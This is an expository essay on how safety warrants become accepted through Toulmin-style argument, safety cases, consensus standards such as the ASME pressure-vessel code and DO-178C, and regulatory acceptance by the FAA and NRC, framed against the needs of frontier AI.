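# How aviation, nuclear, rail and process industries come to accept the reasoning behind safety claims, and what frontier AI lacks

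## What a warrant is and why a safety claim needs an accepted one

Before an airliner carries passengers or a chemical plant starts operating, someone has to claim that it is safe enough, and someone else, usually a regulator, has to decide whether to believe the claim. The claimant offers evidence such as test results, calculations, inspection records and years of operation without trouble. This evidence supports the claim only through a general rule about what such evidence shows, which philosophers of argument call a warrant. Aviation, nuclear power, railways and the process industries (such as refineries and chemical works) have developed many warrants that nearly everyone in the trade accepts. Committees write them into standards, regulators endorse or amend them, courts give them weight, and accidents occasionally show that one is wrong. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable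 general-purpose AI models at a given time, also have to argue that their systems are safe, but they have far fewer accepted warrants to use.

### Toulmin's model

The term "warrant" comes from Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Logicians since Aristotle had laid out arguments as two premises and a conclusion. Toulmin, a philosopher, thought this layout was too crude. He took the law court as his model, where testimony, readings of a statute and pleas for exemption all bear on the verdict in different ways. He imagined one person making an assertion and another repeatedly questioning it.

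Suppose the owner of a steel pressure vessel, a tank that holds gas well above atmospheric pressure, says it will not burst in service. Toulmin calls this assertion the claim. A challenger first asks, "What have you got to go on?" The owner answers with facts, which Toulmin calls the data: inspectors measured the wall at 20 millimetres, and the vessel held one and a half times its working pressure for an hour without leaking.

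The measurements do not yield the claim. The test lasted an hour, on new steel with cold water inside, but the claim covers perhaps thirty years of hot gas and thousands of fillings and emptyings. A challenger can grant every measurement and still ask "How do you get there?" Repeating the test would not help, because the challenger could ask the same question about the second result. The owner needs a general statement, called a warrant, which Toulmin wrote in the form "Given data D, one may take it that C". Here the warrant might be that if a vessel's wall is at least as thick as the design formula in a recognized code requires, and the vessel has held its test pressure, one may take it that the vessel will not burst at its working pressure. This warrant applies equally to any vessel that meets its conditions, not only the owner's.

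A challenger may then doubt the rule itself. The support the owner offers for the rule is called its backing. It might include the mechanics of stress in a curved wall, laboratory tests on the steel, and the service history of vessels that other firms built to the same rule.

The last two parts of Toulmin's model, the qualifier and the rebuttal, both limit the claim. The qualifier is a word such as "necessarily", "probably" or "presumably" that shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant no longer holds. The vessel will presumably not burst, unless corrosion has thinned the wall, the operators have run it above its working pressure, or repeated filling has grown a crack at a weld. Much practical safety work consists of dealing with the rebuttals one at a time, for example by fitting a relief valve or scheduling an inspection for corrosion.

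### Why the rule is not one more fact

A warrant is a rule for stepping from the premises to the claim, not a premise that the owner forgot to mention. Bermejo-Luque (2004), in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, repeats an argument for this that goes back to Lewis Carroll. The argument "A, so B" relies on "if A, then B". If the owner adds that conditional to the premises, the argument becomes "A; if A, then B; so B", which relies on the longer conditional "if A, and if A then B, then B". Adding that one too produces a still longer one. However many premises the owner writes down, a person still has to follow some rule to get from them to the claim.

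The philosopher David Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, also argues that people can tell data and warrants apart in real arguments, which critics had denied. He drew 50 arguments at random from the English-language monographs in a university library and had trouble separating the two in only one.

Hitchcock also points out that a single argument usually has many possible warrants. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. A rule about people born in Bermuda would license that step, and so would a rule about all animals born there, but nationality law doesn't back the rule about animals. Similarly, the data about the vessel fit a rule about carbon-steel cylinders, steel vessels of any shape, or metal containers generally. A wider rule needs more backing because it covers more cases. Hitchcock concludes that what matters is whether any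 of the possible warrants is justified, and that there is little point in asking which one the arguer had in mind. Engineers face this problem whenever a design changes, because a rule that experience supports for one material may not hold for another.

A warrant needs acceptance as well as good support, partly because argument has to stop somewhere. *Toulmin's Field-dependency Thesis and the Threat of Relativism* (Pineau, 2013) quotes Toulmin as writing that if people demanded credentials for every warrant on sight, "argument could scarcely begin". A regulator with a thousand vessels to license cannot reopen the mechanics of steel for each one. Once both sides accept the warrant, they can disagree only about the data, such as whether the wall really is 20 millimetres thick at the welds.

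Warrants also affect which data people collect. Toulmin observed that the facts people cite depend on the warrants they are prepared to work with. Inspectors measure wall thickness rather than record paint color because a rule connects thickness with bursting. Where no rule connects a measurement to a safety claim, a developer may run many tests without anyone being able to tell how far the results bear on the claim.

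### What counts as backing, and for whom

Toulmin held that arguments in every field have the same six-part layout, but that the kind of backing a warrant needs varies by field. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the model, list some of the kinds he described: a taxonomic classification system, a statute, census figures. A statute can back the rule that an owner who follows a certain code has met a legal duty, but not the rule that a 20-millimetre wall will hold. So the same measurements may support two claims, "it will not burst" and "it complies", through warrants whose backing has almost nothing in common.

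He was vague about what a field is. Pineau finds that he variously defines fields by the logical type of their data and conclusions, by academic discipline, and by the kind of problem people are trying to solve. If the kind of problem defines the field, pressure vessels and aircraft fuselages might or might not share one, though both are shells under pressure.

A persistent objection to the thesis is that if each field sets its own standards for arguments, then an argument is good only relative to the people who hold those standards, and no one can say that one field reasons better than another. The argumentation theorist Charles Willard embraced something close to this. In Bermejo-Luque's account of his view, fields are social groups whose standards are conventions that cannot be justified further, so there is no reason to prefer psychology to astrology. Applied to safety, this would mean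 that a trade whose members had all come to accept a lax inspection rule would be right by its own standards, and there would be no other standards to judge it by.

Raziel Abelson raised a related worry in 1961, that outsiders would have to defer to specialists. Pineau replies that someone who isn't a pharmacologist can still see that a drug trial on 90-year-old men is weak evidence about the general population, because the relevant standard is easy enough to learn. But he cannot answer David Godden's version of the objection, that a judge can call an argument good by the standards of field A and bad by those of field B but has no neutral way to rank A above B. Pineau concludes that Toulmin's thesis leads to an unacceptable relativism.

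Bermejo-Luque replies that fields do not supply standards of argument. Anyone can recognize an argument by noticing that someone is offering a reason for a claim. To assess it, she says, one must find out whether the reason is true and whether the warrant is true or highly plausible, and this requirement is the same in every field. A field contributes propositions that its members have already judged true or false. She gives the example of a gene mutation that doctors associate with a form of high blood pressure in the lungs. A layman will find it harder than a doctor to judge an argument that relies on this association because the layman lacks information, but that information is available by the same means doctors used to get it. She adds that many arguments belong to no field, and that nobody could assess them if fields supplied the standards.

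The reply depends on an unusual reading of "warrant". For Bermejo-Luque, the warrant is the particular conditional, "if this vessel's wall is this thick and it held the test, then it will not burst", and the general rule is a reason for believing it. Hitchcock insists that generality is essential to Toulmin's idea. Toulmin's usage suits committees and regulators better, since they deal in general rules. But Bermejo-Luque's point also holds for general rules, because whether vessels that satisfy the rule burst depends on the steel, and an outsider can investigate that. Pineau objects that Bermejo-Luque never explains how declaring warrants true differs from setting standards. The objection has some merit, since she allows that a field may fix some of its truth-values by stipulation.

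Her reply is strongest where the warrant is a matter of physics and weaker where it contains a judgment of value. James Freeman, another contributor to the volume that Hitchcock and Verheij introduce, sorts warrants by how people establish that they are reliable instead of by field. His four types are a priori, empirical, institutional and evaluative. "A wall of this thickness holds" is empirical, "a vessel that meets the code meets the law" is institutional, and "a risk this small is tolerable" is evaluative. An ordinary safety argument may need all three, and information alone will not settle the evaluative one.

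### True, well backed, accepted

Distinguishing three properties of a warrant makes the dispute much less heated. A warrant is true if things turn out as it leads people to expect, for example if vessels that satisfy the rule do not burst, or burst no more often than its qualifier allows. It is well backed if the evidence available at the time gives good reason to rely on it. It is accepted if the people whose decision counts let claimants use it without arguing for it again.

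Pineau uses an example from Hitchcock to distinguish truth from backing. No consistent axiomatization of arithmetic is complete. This was already true in the 1920s, but a logic student then could not have used it to justify a conclusion, because nobody had proved it yet. On Pineau's reading, whether a claim is justified varies between fields and periods, even if its truth does not.

The logician Charles Hamblin had made similar distinctions in *Fallacies* (1970). Teaching notes from McMaster University describe his three families of criteria for judging an argument, which concern whether its premises are true, whether people know them to be true, and whether people accept them. Hamblin thought that in practice arguers often have to make do with acceptance. But *Wittgenstein's Influence on Hamblin's Concept of Dialectical* (2010) quotes his remark that an argument from accepted premises by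 an accepted kind of inference "may or may not be a good one in the full alethic sense", where "alethic" refers to the criteria that concern truth.

Acceptance, backing and truth can occur in any combination. An industry can accept a rule for decades on thin backing because nothing has yet gone wrong. A rule can have excellent backing and still be false, if the steel cracks by some mechanism that no one has thought to test for. And a committee can take years to adopt a sound new method. In *Good Reasoning on the Toulmin Model*, Hitchcock's own requirement concerns backing. The reasoner needs a justified warrant, justified grounds that include all the good relevant information practically obtainable, and justification for assuming that no exception applies. An owner who could have checked for corrosion and did not would fail that test even if the vessel never burst.

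### Safety cases

Engineers adopted Toulmin's scheme through the safety case. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) defines a safety case as written evidence, tied together by a sound and persuasive argument, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. A safety case for a vessel that holds nitrogen indoors therefore does not cover the same vessel holding chlorine on a ship. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to the responses to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases have since spread to railways, cars, medical devices and defence, and AI developers have begun to use the format.

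Bishop and his co-authors worked at Adelard, a London firm that builds and assesses safety cases for clients. Adelard's notation consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The claims and evidence correspond to Toulmin's claims and data, but the "argument" combines his warrant and backing. This makes the diagram simpler, but a reviewer who rejects an argument may think the warrant is wrong, or may think it is plausible but needs better backing, and the notation doesn't separate these two objections. Bishop and his colleagues report that in software safety cases they often find the link between evidence and claim tenuous.

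The most widely used notation is the Goal Structuring Notation, and Hawkins works through an example in it. The top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The strategy below it is to argue over each identified hazard, which leads to three claims, that the developers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The general rule behind the strategy is something like "a device is adequately safe if its makers have dealt adequately with every hazard in the hazard log". An obvious rebuttal is that the log may be incomplete. Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from arguments for having confidence in it, and marking the diagram wherever one bears on the other. This separation gives at least part of the backing its own place again.

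No notation guarantees good content. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Hawkins also cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's argument that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion. Toulmin's challenger can partly correct for this if someone actually takes on the role.

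How much of the argument a claimant has to write depends on the regulator. Prescriptive regulators specify measures, such as a minimum wall thickness or a test pressure. They have settled the warrant in advance, since compliance counts as safety, and the owner need only supply data. Goal-setting regulators specify the result, for instance that the vessel must not endanger anyone, and leave the owner to choose the measures and argue that they suffice. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's software standard sets general goals of this kind, such as a valid specification and its correct implementation. Bishop and colleagues think that relying on standards works well in stable conditions, where long experience supports the accepted practice, and they favor explicit goals where technology changes fast. Adelard makes its living from the goal-based approach, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the firm's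 authority, because a prescribed measure is only as good as the experience behind it and a new technology has little. Under the goal-based approach, the claimant must find a warrant and get the regulator to accept it. This is seldom hard for a steel vessel, since engineering committees have already published one.

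## How committees turn engineering judgment into consensus standards

A committee wrote the rule that connects the thickness of a steel wall with the claim that the vessel will hold, and committees wrote many of engineering's other settled warrants. Such committees publish consensus standards, which are technical documents that the affected parties agree on under published rules of procedure. In the United States, many of those procedures come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI accredits engineering societies and trade associations to write technical standards, on condition that they follow its *Essential Requirements*, but it writes no pressure-vessel rules itself. ANSI (2026) reminded its accredited developers in February that the 2025 edition remained in effect without change.

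### From proposal to revision

A standard starts with a proposal. A steelmaker may want a code to allow a new alloy, or an inspector may have found cracks that the current rule does not cover. The developer (the accredited society or association) notifies ANSI, which announces the project so that anyone who thinks it duplicates or contradicts an existing standard can object early.

The developer also needs a committee to vote on the draft. The developer must open the committee to people the standard directly and materially affects, and may not reserve votes for its own members. It sorts the voters into interest categories, typically producers, users and a "general interest" group that might include academics or consultants. For a safety standard, the committee customarily counts as balanced if no category holds more than a third of the seats.

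A smaller working group usually writes the draft, and ANSI's rules barely cover how it does so. Most of the engineering judgment enters at this stage, as people with test data, failure reports and years of experience in the trade argue over a number until most of them can accept it.

Then the committee votes. Consensus requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity. Under ANSI's example of an adequate threshold, a majority of the members must vote and two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, must approve. If sixteen members of a committee of thirty vote and none abstains, eleven approvals are enough to pass the draft. The public also gets 30 to 60 days to comment, depending on how easily people can obtain the text.

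The developer must try to resolve every written objection, from members or from the public, and must tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. Unresolved objections go back to the whole committee along with the attempted answers, and members may then change their votes. The objector acts as Toulmin's challenger, and the committee must give a reasoned reply, but a two-thirds majority can outvote the objector even if the objection is right.

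An objector who has lost can appeal, first to the developer and then to ANSI. Appeals concern procedure, so ANSI's reviewers check whether the developer answered the objection. They do not decide technical questions, such as whether the wall is thick enough. The developer must review the standard within five years and revise, reaffirm or withdraw it. A standard lapses if ten years pass without any of these actions.

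The procedure is good evidence that a warrant is accepted, since people with opposed interests had the chance to block it. It also reveals some of the backing, because objectors can demand reasons. Whether the warrant is true depends on what the engineers knew when they voted.

### Boiler explosions and the ASME code

The best-known American standard of this kind is older than ANSI's rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade that followed. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that about 100,000 boilers were in service in the United States by 1890. The typical pressure rating had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80, and many users raised the pressure further to get more work out of the engine.

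On 10 March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, levelling the building, killing 58 people and injuring 117. No state had a legal code for boilers at the time, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME says its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code was conceived in 1911 and first published in 1915. The first edition was a single book of 114 small pages, while the 2001 edition had more than 16,000 large pages. More than 800 volunteers work on the code at any one time. Between editions the committees issue "code cases", which permit a material or method that the code does not yet cover. All but one of the fifty states have written parts of the code into law.

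ASME, which sells the code, calls the safety record of vessels built to it "outstanding" but gives no accident rate. Explosions became much rarer over the twentieth century, but steel, welding and inspection improved over the same decades, so the code explains only part of the decline. The committee that wrote the code had one great advantage, a century of failures to draw on. Anyone who proposed a rule in 1911 could ask which of several thousand known explosions it would have prevented.

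ASME's *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2015) opens by stating that ASME developed the code under accredited procedures and that the committee "was balanced to assure that individuals from competent and concerned interests" could take part.

### One design rule, with numbers

For an ordinary cylindrical vessel, Division 1 of the code's Section VIII gives the minimum wall thickness as

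t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

where P is the internal pressure, R the inside radius, S the allowable stress in the steel, and E a factor for the quality of the welded seam.

Most of this is school physics. The gas pushes the two lengthwise halves of the cylinder apart with a force of 2PR per unit length, and two strips of wall, each of thickness t, hold them together. The stress in the wall is therefore PR/t. If S is the greatest stress the designer may allow, the wall must be at least PR/S thick. The 0.6P term is a small correction, because in a thick wall the inner surface carries more stress than the outer.

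The committee's judgment is needed to set S, the allowable stress; the rest can be established without a ballot. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), a report to the US pipeline safety regulator on the ASME code, explains how the code sets S. At room temperature, S is the lower of two figures: the steel's specified minimum tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by 3.5, and two-thirds of its specified minimum yield strength (the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently). Further limits apply at high temperature, because hot steel deforms slowly under a steady load, a process called creep. One of these limits is the average stress that produces 0.01 percent of creep in 1,000 hours.

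A common carbon steel breaks at 485 megapascals (MPa) and yields at 260. Its tensile limit is 485/3.5, or about 139 MPa, and its yield limit is about 173 MPa, so S is the lower figure, 139. Suppose a vessel made from this steel has a radius of one metre and holds gas at 2.5 MPa, roughly 25 times atmospheric pressure. If the manufacturer has X-rayed the whole seam, E is 1 and the wall must be 18.2 millimetres thick. With a millimetre or two added for corrosion, the buyer would order 20-millimetre plate.

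If nobody X-rays the seam, E falls to 0.7 and the required thickness rises by eight millimetres, to 26.2 millimetres, because the weld could contain an undetected flaw.

### How the margin came down

The divisor of 3.5 is a design margin, and it used to be larger. Early editions of the code divided tensile strength by 5, which would give the example vessel a wall 26.2 millimetres thick. A divisor of 4 would give 20.9 millimetres.

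The reduction in the margin from 5 to 4 is poorly documented. In the engineering forum thread *1946 ASME Sect 8*, a contributor called MIMFFS says that the margin fell to 4 in 1944, returned to 5 soon afterwards and changed permanently to 4 in 1951. He was trying to explain why a vessel from 1947 had dimensions that implied a margin of 4 when the 1946 code required 5, and ASME had told him that it kept no code cases from before the early 1970s. A forum post is weak evidence for exact dates, but if these are right, the timing suggests that the first reduction had more to do with a wartime steel shortage than with new knowledge about steel.

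The reasons for the next reduction, from 4 to 3.5 in 1999, are documented. *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), in The Hendrix Group Reporter, cites half a century of progress in steelmaking, in understanding how steel resists cracking, in welding, and in nondestructive inspection. ASME did not change the limit based on yield strength. A Welding Research Council bulletin, WRC (1998), gave the technical justification, and ASME introduced the change through two code cases before amending Division 1 itself.

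All of these grounds suggest that the uncertainty had shrunk. They support a lower number, but not 3.5 rather than, say, 3.3. They also apply only to vessels that benefit from the progress. An owner who used the new margin to justify a higher pressure in a tank welded in 1960 would be applying the warrant outside the conditions that its backing covers.

The divisor is also not a measure of how far a given vessel is from bursting. Lower and his co-authors discuss this for Division 2, a more demanding set of rules whose second class of vessels has a divisor of only 2.4. The margin there has to cover bursting as well as uncertainties in the material, loads, welding, shape and design method. The code has no rule for calculating burst pressure, so engineers cannot use it to find the true margin for a particular design. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Kansas burst vessels built to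 an earlier version of Division 2, which used a divisor of 3. Calculated margins for the test vessels ran from about 2.8 for a stainless steel to about 3.2 for a high-strength steel, so the committee's divisor slightly overstated the margin for the first and slightly understated it for the second.

In return for the lower divisor, Division 2 requires more analysis. Manufacturers must calculate and classify the stresses in detail, including those caused by heating, and check for fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated loading. Lower and colleagues note that Division 1 contains no rules for preventing fatigue failure. With a divisor of 2.4, the tensile limit for the example steel would be 202 MPa. The yield limit of 173 MPa is lower, so it would determine the wall thickness, which would be about 14.5 millimetres.

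### Software: objectives instead of formulas

A laboratory can burst tanks to find out how thick their walls need to be, but software has no equivalent of wall thickness. Software fails because someone specified the wrong thing or made a mistake in writing it, and no formula predicts how many such mistakes remain. Software standards committees have therefore made rules mainly about how developers should work and what records they should produce.

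In civil aviation, the software standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015), compliance with its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the primary route to approval for airliner software for about two decades. Engineers first work out the worst outcome that a software failure could contribute to. That outcome determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

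| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

A typical objective is to check the software requirements against the system's requirements. At Level A, someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives.

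An example illustrates the last column. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the landing gear is up *and* the aircraft is low, but the programmer has typed "or" by mistake. A test with the gear up and the aircraft low runs every statement, which is enough for Level C, and the warning sounds correctly. Adding a test with the gear down and the aircraft high takes the decision both ways, which is enough for Level B, and the warning correctly stays silent. Neither test reveals the mistake. Level A requires tests that change one condition at a time, so the tester must also try the gear down with the aircraft low. The program then sounds the warning when it should stay silent, and the tester finds the mistake.

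This is a plausible reason for the Level A rule, but Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, report in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that experts disagree about how effective such testing is and that little data is public. They also point out that no objective in DO-178C directly measures how the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct. The objectives concern activities and documents from which a reader is supposed to infer correctness.

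The standard does not spell out that inference. The committee that produced DO-178C wrote a companion document with short reasons for some of the objectives, but no overall argument. With backing from NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Michael Holloway set out to reconstruct that argument in a project called Explicate '78. In his first paper, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, he asked what assumptions the guidance relies on and what it claims for test coverage. He then laid out the standard as an assurance case, a broader term that includes safety cases, with one argument that the software does its job and another for having confidence in that argument. Holloway and Graydon published the final report, *Explicate '78*, in 2018.

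In outline, the objectives together form an argument that the software will do what the aircraft needs. The premises are that the requirements given to the programmers express those needs, that each later product, from detailed design to code to the running program, faithfully implements the one before it, and that reviews and tests would have exposed any departure.

Writing out the argument shows that it depends on its opening premise. DO-178C excludes safety analysis from its scope and takes the requirements from engineers who work under another standard. If those requirements specify the wrong behavior, a program can meet all 71 objectives and still be dangerous. In slides from a 2016 workshop, the computer scientist John Rushby traced several in-service problems to faulty software requirements. Graydon and Holloway also cite some evidence that bad requirements cause more trouble than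 bad programming.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industrial plants and elsewhere, defines four safety integrity levels by how rarely a safety function may fail. For a function in continuous use, the top level allows less than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. For software, the standard's tables grade techniques at each level as "highly recommended", "recommended", "not recommended", or without any recommendation. A developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. For writing the software's safety requirements, formal methods, which use mathematics to state exactly what a program must do, have no recommendation at level 1 but are "highly recommended" at level 4. Using artificial intelligence to correct faults is "not recommended" at level 2 and above.

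The grades record what experienced people think is good practice. No measurements show that teams using the level 4 techniques produce software that fails a tenth as often as software from teams using the level 3 techniques, though the layout of the standard could lead readers to think so. The divisor in the vessel code is also a judgment, but the researchers in Kansas could compare it with burst tanks.

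### Do software standards make systems safer?

Graydon and Holloway write that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one unless somebody collects the right data. They held a workshop in 2014 to plan the experiment and found that there was no agreed definition of what it means for a standard to work.

Different definitions of what it means for a standard to work call for different evidence. Most people seem to mean that it reduces uncertainty about whether a system is safe. But a standard might only prevent the mistakes that caused earlier problems, in which case it may do little for a new kind of system. It might keep incompetent firms out; several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Or it might give inspectors the power to refuse approval, so that a good inspector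 would save lives even with a mediocre standard.

Each way of finding out has a serious drawback. Researchers could compare the dangerous faults that turn up in software built to different standards, but companies guard that data, count faults differently, and work in industries that differ in many other ways. Experimenters could plant faults in a program and count how many of them reviewers find with and without a given technique. That would establish cause and effect, but the volunteers would mostly be students working on small programs. A survey could show whether inspectors interpret an objective the same way, but not whether the objective does any good. Testing techniques one at a time would miss any that work only in combination with another.

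Critics complain that the standards are expensive, focus too much on process and too little on what the software does, and lack evidence for their techniques. Some point to the Common Criteria, a comparable standard for computer security, which seems to have had little effect on the number of known vulnerabilities in products.

Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by defenders who cite aviation's safety record. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and accidents in which it played a part are rare. One researcher they quote holds that approaches of this kind are "proven in some industries (such as aviation) to have lowered accident rates dramatically". But careful companies might both comply with the standard and build safe aircraft, so their care could explain both. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and doing so would be hard because such accidents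 are very rare, the standard has changed between editions, and some assessors are said to be lenient. Even if the standard did reduce accidents in the past, it might not do so for more complex and more autonomous systems.

They are right about what the record can prove, but it is still good evidence that the whole arrangement of standard, inspectors, experienced firms and cautious design has worked for the aircraft built so far. It does not show which part of the arrangement to keep when something changes. Rushby (2016) writes, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". The revision to DO-178C took about a decade, while unmanned aircraft and new ways of writing software arrived much faster. Without knowing why the old rules worked, it is hard to predict how well they will work for these newer technologies.

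### Who sits on the committee

The people who write standards mostly work for companies that will have to follow them. They may therefore agree on whatever those companies already do or, less seriously, on something vague. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, offers guidance "to help avoid" risks. Graydon and Holloway note that this does not promise to make the remaining risk acceptable under any well-known theory. They add that it may be unfair to expect more of a consensus document that must suit a whole supply chain. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, and competitors may be unable to agree on it even when they can agree on a test method.

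The best-known case of outright abuse happened at ASME. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel was selling a device that shut off a boiler's burner after a short delay when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the relevant rules. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft an inquiry to ASME about such delays, and the chairman wrote the answer, which implied that they were unsafe. ASME handled the letter as an unofficial reply, so the balanced committee never voted on it. The manufacturer's salesmen used the letter against Hydrolevel. In 1982, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

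The usual defence of industry's role is that the people with the knowledge, who have seen vessels crack, work for the firms that build, run, inspect or insure them. These firms also disagree, because a manufacturer saves money on a thinner wall but the plant owner and the insurer pay if it bursts. Each has engineers who can argue its case. This defence is fairly strong for pressure vessels but weaker where the people at risk are neither buyers nor sellers. The neighbors of a chemical plant, for example, would need both expertise and someone to pay for their time to take part. ANSI's one-third limit applies to categories of members, not to their funding, and its rules require a test for dominance only after an affected party complains in writing.

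## How regulators accept, amend and refuse standards

A standards committee's vote binds nobody outside the committee, so a manufacturer who builds to the ASME code has met a legal duty only where a public authority has decided that following the code is enough. The authority may reject any clause it thinks weak. Three US safety regulators make this decision differently. For small airplanes, the FAA announces in advance which standards it will accept as a way of meeting its rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the ASME code part of federal law, with corrections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets the owners of hazardous chemical plants choose their own standards and judges the choice afterwards, when an inspector visits.

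The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using those standards would be unlawful or impractical. It also directs agencies to take part in the work of the committees that develop the standards.

### Aviation: acceptance in advance

Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats, used to prescribe design details. In 2013 Congress told the FAA to replace these with rules about results and to use consensus standards to clarify how particular designs could achieve them. The FAA rewrote part 23 accordingly in December 2016, and the engineering detail moved into documents called means of compliance.

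In Advisory Circular 23.2010-1, the FAA (2017) defines a means of compliance as a detailed design standard that, if met, achieves the safety intent of a rule. A *method* of compliance is how the applicant will show that the design meets the standard, such as by ground test, flight test, analysis, or comparison with an earlier design. If a standard requires an engine mount to withstand a forward load of 18 times the engine's weight, that requirement is part of the means, and pulling on the mount in a test rig is the method. In Toulmin's terms, the means supplies the warrant and the method produces the data.

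The FAA's acceptance of a means of compliance can take six forms:

- formal acceptance of a consensus standard, which the FAA announces in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal;
- a reference to a consensus standard in an FAA advisory circular;
- an advisory circular that itself describes a means of compliance;
- an issue paper, in which the FAA and an applicant settle a question about a particular project;
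- a policy statement;
- any other FAA document that shows acceptance, such as a special condition, which is a requirement written for a design feature the rules did not foresee.

The old prescriptive text of part 23 is still available as a means of compliance, so a manufacturer with a conventional design can work much as before. Acceptance always depends on whether the means of compliance suits the particular airplane and technology.

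An applicant who wants to depart from the accepted means must identify the parts it will not follow, offer a substitute, and explain why the substitute meets the intent of the rule. The local certification office then decides whether the proposal needs an issue paper and review at a higher level. It considers the safety risk, the technical quality of the proposal, past practice, and anything controversial or confusing. It also considers the applicant's technical ability, so a new company may have a harder time than an established one with the same argument.

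The FAA warns applicants that this can take considerable extra time. The agency does not share an alternative means of compliance with anyone else unless the applicant agrees, though it suggests that the applicant offer it to a standards committee. Engineers at other firms may therefore not know about a warrant that the FAA has accepted, in which case they cannot reuse it or check it for mistakes.

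### What the FAA did with one standard

Formal acceptance can involve a lot of editing, as it did when the FAA accepted ASTM F3264-24. ASTM International is a standards organization, and F3264-24 is an umbrella document that refers to more than thirty detailed standards on subjects from fuel tanks to flight recorders. A committee that includes the FAA wrote those standards. In a notice of 20 May, *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the FAA accepted the package as the basis for complying with 65 sections of part 23. The acceptance covers only the revisions that F3264-24 names, so a new version balloted by ASTM does not change what the FAA has accepted.

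Many of the standards were accepted without changes, including those on fuel storage, weight and balance, ice protection, flight controls, and aeroelasticity (which covers flutter, a destructive vibration).

The FAA rewrote clauses in other standards. A standard on how system failures affect the airplane's structure used the words "remote" and "extremely improbable" in its charts. The FAA replaced "remote" with a probability of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. It replaced "extremely improbable" with 10⁻⁸ for most airplanes and 10⁻⁹ for the largest class, which carries 10 to 19 passengers. Previously, engineers who agreed on how often a failure would happen could still have disagreed about whether it was remote. Now they can disagree only about the frequency. An applicant may still propose other probabilities, which the FAA will consider case by case.

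Other changes concern when a rule applies. One ASTM standard offers simplified methods for calculating the loads on an airplane. The FAA limited them to small, slow airplanes and required designers who use the main set of methods to use all of them together. Several other standards included tables that specify which airplanes must meet which requirements. The FAA deleted those tables and reserved the decision for its own Policy and Standards Division.

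The FAA also declined to accept some material for general use. Applicants may propose the ASTM standard on electric propulsion, but the agency will decide on it project by project. For low-speed flight characteristics, which bear on stalling, the FAA did not accept every alternative in the 2021 version and continues to accept the 2016 version. It removed a section of the battery standard and referred applicants with lithium batteries to a document published by RTCA, the body that publishes DO-178C. ASTM had no provisions on seaplane buoyancy, so the FAA allowed applicants to use three sections of the old part 23.

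A footnote limits the whole list to "traditional part 23 airplanes" and excludes "novel designs". Unmanned airplanes and those that take off vertically may fall outside it, so their makers may need to propose their own means of compliance. This is sensible, because the experience behind the standards comes from conventional airplanes, but it requires more argument from the companies that have less precedent to rely on.

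The FAA stresses that conforming to the notice is voluntary. A manufacturer can choose not to use the ASTM standards, but must then get the FAA's agreement on another way to satisfy part 23.

### Nuclear power: the standard becomes law

The NRC adopts standards through incorporation by reference. Its regulation on codes and standards, 10 CFR 50.55a, names particular editions of the ASME code, and the provisions it takes from them bind nuclear plants as if the NRC had written them.

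*Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, a proposed rule the NRC published on 27 February 2026, describes how the agency reviews each new edition of the ASME code. NRC engineers first sit on the ASME committees and join in the technical debates. They then discuss the new provisions and their justifications with other specialists at the agency. Finally, NRC management reviews and approves a position on each provision as part of the rulemaking. ASME may adopt a provision that the NRC's representatives opposed. If the NRC has a significant concern about it, the agency attaches a condition, which can modify the provision or forbid its use. Conditions can also relax the code where research or experience has shown that a provision is stricter than necessary.

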